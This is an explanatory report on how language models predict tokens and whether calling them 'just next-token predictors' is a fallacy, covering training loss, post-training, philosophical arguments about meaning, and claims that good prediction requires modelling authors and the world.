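# Is it a fallacy to dismiss language models as merely predicting text?

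## What does it mean to say that a language model predicts text?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training the network on enormous amounts of writing. Many people argue that such a system cannot understand or reason, because all it does is predict text. Others call that argument a fallacy. Both sides usually accept that a language model predicts text. In this report, "the predictor description" means that statement alone, with nothing inferred from it. The description can mean several things, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear how the models work.

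The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the idea of predicting text to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in the late 1940s. To measure how much information English contains, Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter and corrected them when they were wrong. Between 1975 and 1985, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" for programs that supported speech recognition by counting which words tend to follow which.

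But counting works only for very short sequences of words. *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023) notes that English has about 40,000 common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples. A crawl of the web yields perhaps a few hundred billion words. Any useful model therefore has to estimate probabilities for sequences that never occur in its training text, and a large language model does so with a neural network instead of a table of counts.

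### One step of the process

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, and the boundaries between tokens don't have to follow grammar or arithmetic. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 handles as "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 treats the number 940 as one token but splits 941 into "9" and "41". This inconsistency largely explains why such models have struggled with arithmetic on long numbers.

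The network converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In their example "all" receives a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (These four add up to exactly 1, so the figures are a simplification for teaching. A real model spreads some probability over all the other tokens too.)

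The program around the network draws one token, say "all", and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, "So long and thanks for all", and this time assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the numbers the network computes change only because the text does.

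The drawing step, which engineers call sampling, affects the quality of the text. When Wolfram had GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, pick the most probable token every time, the text soon became confused and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks lower-ranked tokens. Wolfram reports that a value of 0.8 works best for essays, though he says no theory supports the figure. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different replies. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against judging a model by one reply, because the network has learned a distribution of possible continuations and a dull or strange answer is a single draw from it under particular settings.

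A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account when it predicts each token. This limit is called the context window, and in modern models it is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The window holds the user's prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the part of the reply already written. Lin compares it to a bounded working memory. Text outside the window can affect the next token only if training on that text changed the model's weights.

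### What training adjusts

Training begins with random weights, so the first predictions are essentially no better than chance. Developers then run the network over existing text, in which the true next token is always available for comparison, and after each comparison an algorithm changes the weights slightly so that the true token becomes more probable. The quantity that this procedure reduces is the loss. For a single token it is

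loss = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A true token with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.25 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 0.01 costs about 6.6 bits. If the model had given the true token a probability of 1, the cost would be zero.

Nanochat, a small open-source project for building a chat model, has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. A network that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 15 bits on every token. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text, and large reductions come from raising the very low probabilities that the model gave to tokens that actually occur. If the model gives the two tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the average loss is about 3.8 bits. Raising the second probability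 to 0.1 lowers the average to about 2.2 bits, although the model still rates that token as unlikely.

The logarithm also penalises false certainty. If writers continue a phrase with "all" half the time and with "the" the other half, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "all" 0.9 and "the" 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits when "all" turns up but 3.3 bits when "the" does, so its average is about 1.7 bits. A model therefore minimises its average loss by matching the true frequencies. Even then, the average loss on new text cannot fall to zero as long as people continue the same words in different ways.

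For each token, the loss depends only on the probability the network assigned to the true token, not on how the network computed that probability.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Few people ever use one, and its behaviour can surprise those who know only finished assistants. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year" and went on to an election to Congress in 1887, without giving a name. None of this is true of Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880, but it reads like a political history book. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic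 pentameter, the model continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among some documents.

Piper's explanation is that a question in ordinary text is not usually followed by its answer. This is true of her example but not of every context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the web also has many quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions, so a good base model that receives "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" should give "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin". A base model produces an answer when an answer is the likely continuation of the text. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor by present standards, and some of the nonsense in her results is specific to that model. But OpenAI's early work with the larger GPT-3 also found that the model tended to continue a request instead of fulfilling it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a case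 in which a request to translate "The small dog" into French led to "The small dog crossed the road."

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first continue next-token prediction on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, counting the loss only on the response tokens. They then collect comparisons in which people, or another model, pick the better of two replies, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and the model is rewarded for a correct result rather than for matching an existing text. As Lin stresses, all of these stages change the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate filter to an unchanged model. *Product, UX, and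 Model Character*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, quotes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the training that turns Claude "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant".

### Four things the description can refer to

Piper concludes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "are not, in fact, simply next-token predictors". A reader replied under her article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of its production, and that later training only shifts the distribution. The two are mostly talking about different things, though their claims seem to contradict each other. "It predicts text" can refer to the training objective, the form of the output, the computation inside the network, or the product people use.

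The claim that a language model predicts text can be a statement about its training objective. In that sense, it is true of a base model because engineers chose a loss that trains the model to predict text, as anyone with access to the training code can confirm. It is also true of the first stage of post-training, in which the model still learns to predict the tokens of a sample response. It describes only part of the training of an assistant that has also been trained on preferences or rewards, and Piper's objection is strongest in this case.

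The reader's reply is right about the form of the output. In the left-to-right models that dominate today, each run of the network produces a probability for every possible next token, however the model was trained. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about agents, which are models that can operate other programs, since the model generates a command to search the web just as it generates other text. Both points are true by construction. But preference training changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how existing texts continue, and one can check it against such texts. In an assistant after preference training, 0.44 is the chance that the assistant itself will write "all" (at a temperature that leaves the distribution unchanged), so text written by somebody else can't show whether the figure is right.

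Claims about the computation inside the network need separate evidence. People who say that a model merely predicts text often mean that it strings words together according to how frequently they occur together. Neither the training objective nor the output format shows whether that is true. Jurafsky and Martin can explain generation while treating the network as a black box that takes in tokens and outputs a distribution over the next token, because many different mechanisms fit that description. Both a table of word-pair counts and Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, fit it.

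Some facts about a model's internal workings follow from its design. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish the properties a model has before training, such as its architecture, learning objective and training data, from those it has afterwards, such as its behaviour and internal processing. Theorists can prove from the architecture alone that a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, cannot solve certain problems unless engineers modify it or change how they run it. Within these limits, training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, and engineers do not specify the resulting weights in advance. Researchers have to find out what these weights do by testing the model on unfamiliar cases and by altering its internal states to see how the output changes.

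A deployed product contains more than the network. When someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window, the product silently puts a system prompt before the question. This is a set of standing instructions about role and tone, and Claude's runs to thousands of tokens. The company also chooses the temperature and may add filters, a search tool or a store of notes from earlier conversations. Lin attributes the cautious voice of chat assistants partly to such defaults, none of which is intrinsic to the model. Such a product is designed around a next-token predictor, but finding out what it can do requires testing the whole system. Lin therefore asks anyone making a claim about a system's abilities to specify the tools, surrounding software and sampling settings that produced them.

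## What is the dismissal, and why is it called a fallacy?

In June 2025 the writer Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Kelsey Piper, who attacks his article in The Argument, also quotes his claim that they produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow another. Such claims are older than ChatGPT. In 2020, shortly after OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, an essayist in The Conversation called the model "a language smoke machine, entirely hollow of any actual human trait or psyche". The essayist held that GPT-3 was just an algorithm and that nobody should expect any kind of reasoning from it.

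Both writers go further than the predictor description. They conclude from the way a model produces text that it lacks understanding, thought or reasoning, and this inference is the dismissal. Written out in full, it has three lines:

1. A language model produces text by predicting the next token.
2. Nothing that produces text by predicting the next token can understand.
3. Therefore a language model does not understand.

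Harper's sentences give the first premise and the conclusion but leave out the premise that connects them, that all text predictors lack understanding. The conclusion follows only if that premise is included, so the dismissal depends on whether anyone can support it. A table of word-pair counts predicts text, and nobody thinks the table understands anything, but this example supports only the weaker claim that some text predictors lack understanding.

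The argument is also more persuasive because "predicting" is ambiguous. If the premise about language models describes their training or output, it is largely true but gives no reason to think that they can't understand. If it means that models only check which words often occur together, it would make the conclusion much more plausible, but it needs its own evidence. Harper's phrase about statistically informed guesses reads most naturally in the second sense.

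A related inference is that if a program can be described briefly, people fully understand it. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the common remark that nobody really knows how language models work, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy recently wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. But researchers who call a model a black box are usually referring to its trained weights, which Karpathy's code does not explain.

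### Where critics locate the mistake

Millière and Buckner call the mistake the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because one can explain its operations in less abstract and more deflationary terms, such as next-token prediction, statistical calculation or linear algebra. They point out that, by the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought because it is a collection of neurons firing. They allow that such an argument can succeed if the critic also has evidence that a system of that type inherently cannot have the capacity.

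The piano example shows that the inference is invalid, but it doesn't make understanding in a language model any more likely. Nobody can explain how operations on tokens would produce understanding as clearly as we can explain how hammers and strings produce a chord, and that is a fair reason for caution.

Facts about how a system works can count against its intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose conversation nobody could tell from an adult's. Researchers had stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask, and the machine looked the answers up. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent. A machine that only looks up an answer has not worked it out. But a machine could multiply lists of numbers or predict the next token either by lookup or by some more flexible procedure, so we can't tell from either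 fact whether it works its answers out.

Millière and Buckner therefore propose to treat lookup as a null hypothesis and see whether evidence refutes it. Comparative psychologists have long done something similar, trying to explain an animal's behaviour by reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting the animal with more. The lookup hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously because neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to learn, and lawsuits against OpenAI document cases in which its models reproduced long stretches of copyrighted text word for word. Millière and Buckner argue that models nevertheless do more than look things up. Unlike the bare dismissal, the claim that a model only retrieves stored text can be tested by experiment.

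Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, had a different objection. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), he mocked "the religion of Justaism", whose followers say GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. When someone on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization. He argues that whether AI will match people at every task, or threaten them, is logically separate from whether it truly thinks, so his objection does not depend on models thinking.

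Piper similarly calls the slogan "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for claims about climate change that are rarely technically false but mislead educated readers. She concedes that giving up the slogan settles very little, because there would still be arguments on both sides about whether AI will wipe out office jobs or ever develop a will that conflicts with human interests.

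The psychologists Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) have since made Aaronson's joke into a more exact criticism. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, they distinguish "it's just a next-token predictor" from "it's just a machine". People who make the first remark assume that a simple training objective must produce a simple system, but evolution, they note, also has a simple objective. The strongest form of the second remark defines thinking as something only humans do. Hussain and colleagues grant that this is logically valid but consider it unproductive, because research on animal minds progressed by applying to other species terms once reserved for humans. In a milder form, people who make the second remark ask for very strong evidence, because people readily attribute thought to even the simplest programs. Hussain and colleagues accept that danger but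 also point to the well-documented opposite tendency to prefer a human adviser over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

Their main complaint about both remarks is that people who make them often fail to say which capacity the model lacks. That is a fair demand, but meeting it doesn't repair the argument. "It cannot multiply large numbers, because it predicts text" names a precise, testable capacity but gives no evidence that predicting text is what prevents the model from having it.

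In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) focus on the word "just". They ask why a sceptic who reduces a chat model to next-token prediction shouldn't go one level further down and call it just a number cruncher. Their answer is that engineers adjusted the number crunching to predict words, which makes the system a word predictor. But engineers then adjusted the same system to answer questions, give advice and keep an agreeable tone, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer and an adviser.

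Grzankowski and colleagues think chat models are like Play-Doh, because post-training altered them for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer started selling it as one, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems hardly to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues count it as just a water displacer.

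This argument is about function, or what a thing is for, and a thing can have abilities that are not its function. Grzankowski and colleagues say that WD-40 is good at lubricating. A base model optimised only for prediction could likewise reason well even though reasoning is not its function. And a chat model optimised to give advice could do so without understanding any of it. The argument therefore bears on what people should call these systems and what standards they should apply to them, but leaves open whether the systems understand.

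Their other, stronger argument is about explanation. Suppose one model is trained on baseball questions and another on baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone cannot explain why only the first can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and only the second can explain how to whisk an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues compare people who say "just next token" with biologists who held that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the genome they belong to, while selection on the whole genome favours keeping it in working order. A biologist who considers only competition between genes overlooks selection on the whole genome. Similarly, an account of how a model adds one token after another omits the learned structure that determines which tokens it adds.

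Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that a language model is a next-token predictor and also a device for mapping the network of relations between tokens. A sceptic like Harper could agree and still deny that such a network amounts to understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside. They also distinguish the dismissal they criticise from the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", with no knowledge of what their words mean. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that a next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and that a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything.

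### Simplified people

Critics also complain that the dismissal relies on too simple a picture of people. The complaint covers three mistakes, and a sceptic can make one without the others.

One is to compare the model with an idealised thinker. The 2020 essay in The Conversation cited a passage in which GPT-3 predicted that someone could die suddenly after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. In another passage, the model suggested cutting a door in half to get a table through a doorway that was too small. The essayist concluded that a system with any sense of what the world is like would not produce such solutions. Hussain and colleagues reply to such arguments that people also fall for many fallacies and illusions, which are harder for people to notice because they share them. A sceptic who takes a model's elementary errors as proof that it doesn't think should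 either apply the same test to people or explain how the errors differ. They may well differ, since few adults would make the mistake about grape juice. But to show that they do, the sceptic would need to compare patterns of error in people and models, and two passages are too few for that.

Another mistake is to assume that a model predicts text the way a person guesses a word. Phrases such as "word guessing program" and "spicy autocomplete", which Piper collects, suggest someone quickly finishing a friend's sentence with little thought. But having to assign a probability to the next token doesn't determine what method a model uses. Similarly, a person asked to complete "17 × 24 =" can guess, recall the answer or do the multiplication, though guessing will rarely produce 408.

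Against the guessing picture, Piper points out that chat models can, when asked, write grammatical text that is very surprising in its context. She wonders how a system that could only give the likeliest token would do that. Her example counts against the idea that the models always choose the most common phrase, but it is compatible with the predictor description, because surprising text is a likely continuation of a request for it.

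The remaining mistake is to treat the people who wrote the training text as simple, which makes their writing look easy to predict. What people write depends on their motives, not only on how often words occur. Hussain and colleagues argue that a model could predict the text better if it captured those motives and used them. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about subject matter in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026): some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. These arguments are reasons to think that training on prediction might favour understanding. Whether it produces understanding depends on what a given network can learn, and on whether simpler methods would predict the text nearly as well.

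Not every dismissal makes this last mistake of treating authors as simple. The essayist in The Conversation wrote that reconstructing the thinking behind a text is impossible without studying the thinking itself. That treats authors as too complicated for a model to recover from their words.

### Supplying the missing premise

An invalid inference can still have a true conclusion. Hussain and colleagues make no positive case for or against cognition in language models, and they say so. A sceptic can therefore accept every criticism above and still give a reason why a text predictor must lack a particular capacity.

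*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions. It also argues that language models cannot have such intentions, and concludes that what they write has no literal meaning.

They support the premise about intentions with the example of Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she has seen the animal there. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, although every listener had a better interpretation available. They find that meaning also depends on the speaker's intention for pronouns, words such as "tall", and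 "boot", which is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain.

They generalise from these cases to all words. A string of sounds or letters has no meaning by itself, and people could use it under countless different conventions. Something has to connect a particular use of the string to one set of conventions, and they argue that only the speaker's beliefs and intentions can. Since this may sound too intellectual, they add that these beliefs and intentions can be implicit. On their account, an implicit belief is a system of internal representations that correspond to the things they represent, and an implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. Sita intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal is what leads her to speak.

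Several philosophers and linguists have proposed other sources of meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to each. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though it is her only belief about him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that her word refers to Peano because she picked it up from a community that uses it for him, and that a model trained on that community's text is in the same position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that a person who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must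 be very slight and that they see no clear argument that a model lacks it. The dispute therefore depends again on whether models have intentions.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. They hold that a system's word can refer to the dominant causal source of the information connected with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while the model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for the name. The name might then have no dominant source, or it might refer to a famous boxer even when the model's output gives another Muhammad's credit score.

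Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill explain the meaning of logical words by their role in reasoning. On this view, a system that moves from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and back again, would mean *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. They say the pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B already express claims.

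Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's output gets its meaning from the training text, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from the original. Because a model does not simply copy, they add that training makes its output sensitive to whether people can understand it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with an imaginary language, English*, which has the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text with the same statistics as English text would learn the same weights, so in their view the model is sensitive to the statistics and not to the meaning. But it is hard to hold the statistics fixed while the meanings change. If "umbrella" meant a kind of soup, people would write it less often near "rain", unless "rain" and many other words changed their meanings to match. The thought experiment works only if a whole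 community uses words with changed meanings and still happens to produce exactly the same patterns.

The other premise, that models cannot have the right intentions, is more doubtful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport, so nothing inside the model could settle which is meant. This is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the network starts with a fixed vector for each token, then updates it layer by layer with information from earlier tokens, so the result can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Millière and Buckner describe having a single fixed vector for "bank", whether of a river or of money, as a limitation of an older generation of word models. The objection about people called Muhammad relies on the same outdated picture. This doesn't prove that an updated vector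 refers to anything, but it removes one argument that it couldn't.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast a model with Sita when someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. They write that she presumably interprets the place names, recalls the possible routes, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and answers because she wants to be sincere. The model breaks the question into tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. They describe Sita using beliefs and concepts, but the model using tokens and vectors. A description of Sita as a set of firing neurons would also leave out any beliefs about trains. Their account of her is also a tidy reconstruction that doesn't draw on experiments on how people recall a route, so this part of their case comes close to comparing the model with an idealised thinker.

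Their appeal to training repeats the dismissal by inferring what is inside a model from what its training rewarded. They argue that because models learn to predict tokens from start to finish, any implicit beliefs a model has must be about correlations between tokens, and any intention must be to predict the next one. But they define implicit beliefs and intentions as internal representations that correspond to things and lead to behaviour. Researchers can investigate whether training on text produces such representations, and the training objective alone does not rule them out. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models have intentions. Models that write and repair software over many steps appear to plan, but their goals come from a user's prompt, and each session typically starts without memory of the last.

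Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion would be narrower than Harper's. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. One could doubt that the sentences mean anything when that person says them without doubting that the person has a mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from what models write. They compare a model's output to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand by accident and that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail as if somebody had written it, and reading a model's output that way often leads to true beliefs.

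### How many sceptics make the bare inference?

Hussain and colleagues, who criticise the dismissal, keep a web page of quotations and report that remarks about next-token prediction are more frequent, and often more explicit, than remarks that a machine cannot think. Such examples cannot show what share of sceptics argue this way, but a reader can test a particular sceptic's argument by removing the claim about prediction and seeing what remains.

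Little remains of the sentences that Piper quotes from Harper, but she acknowledges that his article cites experts and books, so its full case may be stronger. Much more remains of the essay in The Conversation. Its writer argues that GPT-3 has no experience of the world, cites the philosopher John Searle's view that only machines with causal powers equivalent to those of brains could think, and warns that readers do most of the work of making sense of the text. These claims are open to dispute, and the mistakes about juice and doorways came from a 2020 model, but the claims are the kind of premises that the bare inference lacks.

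Some people repeat the slogan but draw different conclusions from it. A personal blog post, jsr6720's *AI and the man behind the curtain*, quotes Harper's description of models as "impressive probability gadgets" and calls the idea of statistically chained words an oversimplification that still captures the main point. The blogger worries that people don't know where their conversations end up and that the systems reinforce whatever users already feel. Both worries would be just as serious if the models understood every word. The reader who defended Harper under Piper's article also had other grounds for doubt. A model had left subtle bugs in the reader's software project, and the reader asked where all the new software was if these systems were so good at writing it.

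The more academic sceptics often don't argue from prediction. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues deny that large models are best viewed as intelligent agents, and compare them to writing, print and internet search, which also give people access to information that others have gathered. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Searle from their criticism, along with Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They also exempt researchers who document particular failures, since these researchers are measuring the limits of an ability, not denying outright that it exists.

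Critics of the dismissal can also misread their opponents. Grzankowski and colleagues say the AI researcher Murray Shanahan spells out the view that language models are just next-token predictors. In the lines they quote, Shanahan calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what a model does. But he then writes that prediction is sufficient for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen before, so he is not inferring that a model cannot solve them because it predicts tokens.

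## What does predicting human text require?

Some critics of the dismissal also argue that a model must understand at least some of what a text is about to predict it well. The best-known version of this argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose neural network research prepared the way for language models. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) quotes his answer to people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. Hinton says that to be really good at predicting the next word, you have to understand what is being said, and "that's the only way". In his view, training a system to predict well therefore forces it to understand.

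Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that the statistics of text come from people, who have thoughts and feelings and do things in certain ways, so a system that captures the statistics has to capture something about people. Patel had suggested that prediction could match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could extrapolate how a person of far greater ability would behave, even if no such person exists.

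Hinton and Sutskever need two claims. The first is that the best possible predictor of human text would have to keep track of people and the world. The second is that actual models predict well enough that they must be doing the same. There is a good case for the first claim, but the second is much harder to establish.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a system trained to predict human text can need more ability than the people who wrote it. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which every line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer of the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict the rest of the line from "8633", a reader has to find the factors, which can take 24 trial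 divisions. An ordinary computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but nobody has published a method that would let it recover them from their product in a practical amount of time.

The difficulty of predicting text depends on the order in which it gives its facts. Once the reader has seen 89, they can find 97 by dividing the product by it. If the list put the primes first, predicting the product would take only a multiplication. Ordinary writing often puts the outcome first too. A match report gives the score before it describes the goals, so a reader has to predict the score without the information that explains it.

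Yudkowsky grants that GPT will obviously not predict such lists when the primes are large. He uses the example to show, correctly, that the training objective still favours greater ability even after a model surpasses the writers.

Daniel Reeves, in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), gives a less mathematical example, which he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In it, doctors are writing case notes on patients with a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctor can observe and record this without a theory of the disease, but a system that has read only as far as the cough has to predict the fever. Reeves argues that a system that kept getting better at such predictions would eventually have built a theory of the disease.

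As Reeves says, a weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". A theory lowers the loss only where it predicts better than that association, for instance if this disease causes fever in farmers but not in their children. The training text would also have to include enough notes to show the pattern, and together those notes would contain information that none of the doctors had.

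Soares and Yudkowsky wrote a book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on its website, applies the argument to thought. In its example, a student asks a physics professor a question, the professor considers it in silence, and the transcript records only the answer. To predict the answer accurately, a system has to predict what the professor thought during the silence. To predict a novel answer the first time it appeared, the system would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

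That is persuasive for a perfect prediction of the whole answer, because nobody could look up an answer that has never appeared before. But a prediction can be good without being perfect. Much of what a professor says is grammar, courtesies and words repeated from the question, and a model can predict these without any physics. Its average loss on the transcript could be low even if it did badly on the few words that give the answer.

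Predicting text is also harder than writing it because a writer needs to produce only one acceptable continuation, while a predictor has to give a high probability to the one the writer chose. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a person who makes up a series of nonsense words ending with "mongo". Anyone can say "mongo", but a predictor would need to know a great deal about the speaker to give it a probability of 20% in advance.

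### Two authors and their sums

A small example shows how a predictor can benefit from inferring something that the text never states. Suppose the training text includes many unsigned pages of addition exercises. Author A gets 95% of the sums right and author B gets 40% right, and each wrote half of the pages. Before seeing any answer on a new page, a predictor should expect a correct one with probability

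0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675

A predictor that ignores the author will give the same 0.675 for every answer on the page. One that takes the author into account can learn from the answers so far. If the first two are correct, that had a probability of 0.95² = 0.9025 under A and 0.40² = 0.16 under B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A wrote the page is now

0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.16) ≈ 0.85

and the probability that the third answer is correct is

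0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 ≈ 0.87

The same calculation covers the other possible beginnings:

| First two answers | Probability that A wrote the page | Probability that the third answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| One right, one wrong, in either order | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Both wrong | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A single mistake counts heavily against A, because B makes mistakes twelve times as often.

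On the third answer, the predictor that ignores the author has an average loss of about 0.91 bits, and the one that infers the author from the answers has about 0.76. A predictor given the author's name would have 0.63, and the inferring predictor's loss gets closer to that figure as the page goes on. The training objective therefore favours a model that tells authors apart, even though it doesn't mention them.

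So far the example has treated answers as right or wrong, but a language model has to assign probabilities to tokens. To put 0.87 on the correct answer after "17 + 26 =", the model has to put it on 43, so it also needs a way to calculate the sum. B's mistakes may also have a pattern. If B always forgets to carry, B's wrong answer will be 33, and a predictor that has recognised B should give 33 a high probability. It then needs both the right method and B's wrong one. Yudkowsky is referring to this when he writes that training teaches GPT models to predict human errors, which is different from making them.

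Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, qualified this in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that led to it. Random errors have no such process to learn. If B's wrong answers were slips of the pen with no pattern, even the best predictor could only spread some probability over the plausible slips.

### What the best predictor has to keep

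In the example, the predictor needs only one number from the page so far, which is the probability that A wrote it. This is a simple case of a belief state, the set of probabilities that a predictor should give to the hidden states of a source after seeing its output so far. Here the hidden state is the author, who stays the same for the whole page. In other texts it changes, as when a different character starts to speak, and the predictor then has to allow for the change each time it reads a token. If *b*(*i*) is the present probability of hidden state *i*, and the token *x* appears, the updated probability of state *j* is

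*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) · P(*x*, *j* | *i*) ÷ P(*x*)

where P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the chance that a source in state *i* produces *x* and moves to *j*, and P(*x*) is the total probability that the predictor gave to *x*. If the source never changes state, this is the calculation for the two authors.

Hidden states are just as useful for predicting ordinary prose. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the example of a writer who went to a nearby bar, met some old friends "and ordered a". The next word is probably "beer" or "cocktail". A predictor that used only the last few words would have no information about the bar, and might predict a three-course menu. Kong and colleagues model this by giving each document a hidden context that shifts the probabilities of its words. The predictor isn't given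 the context and has to estimate it from the words.

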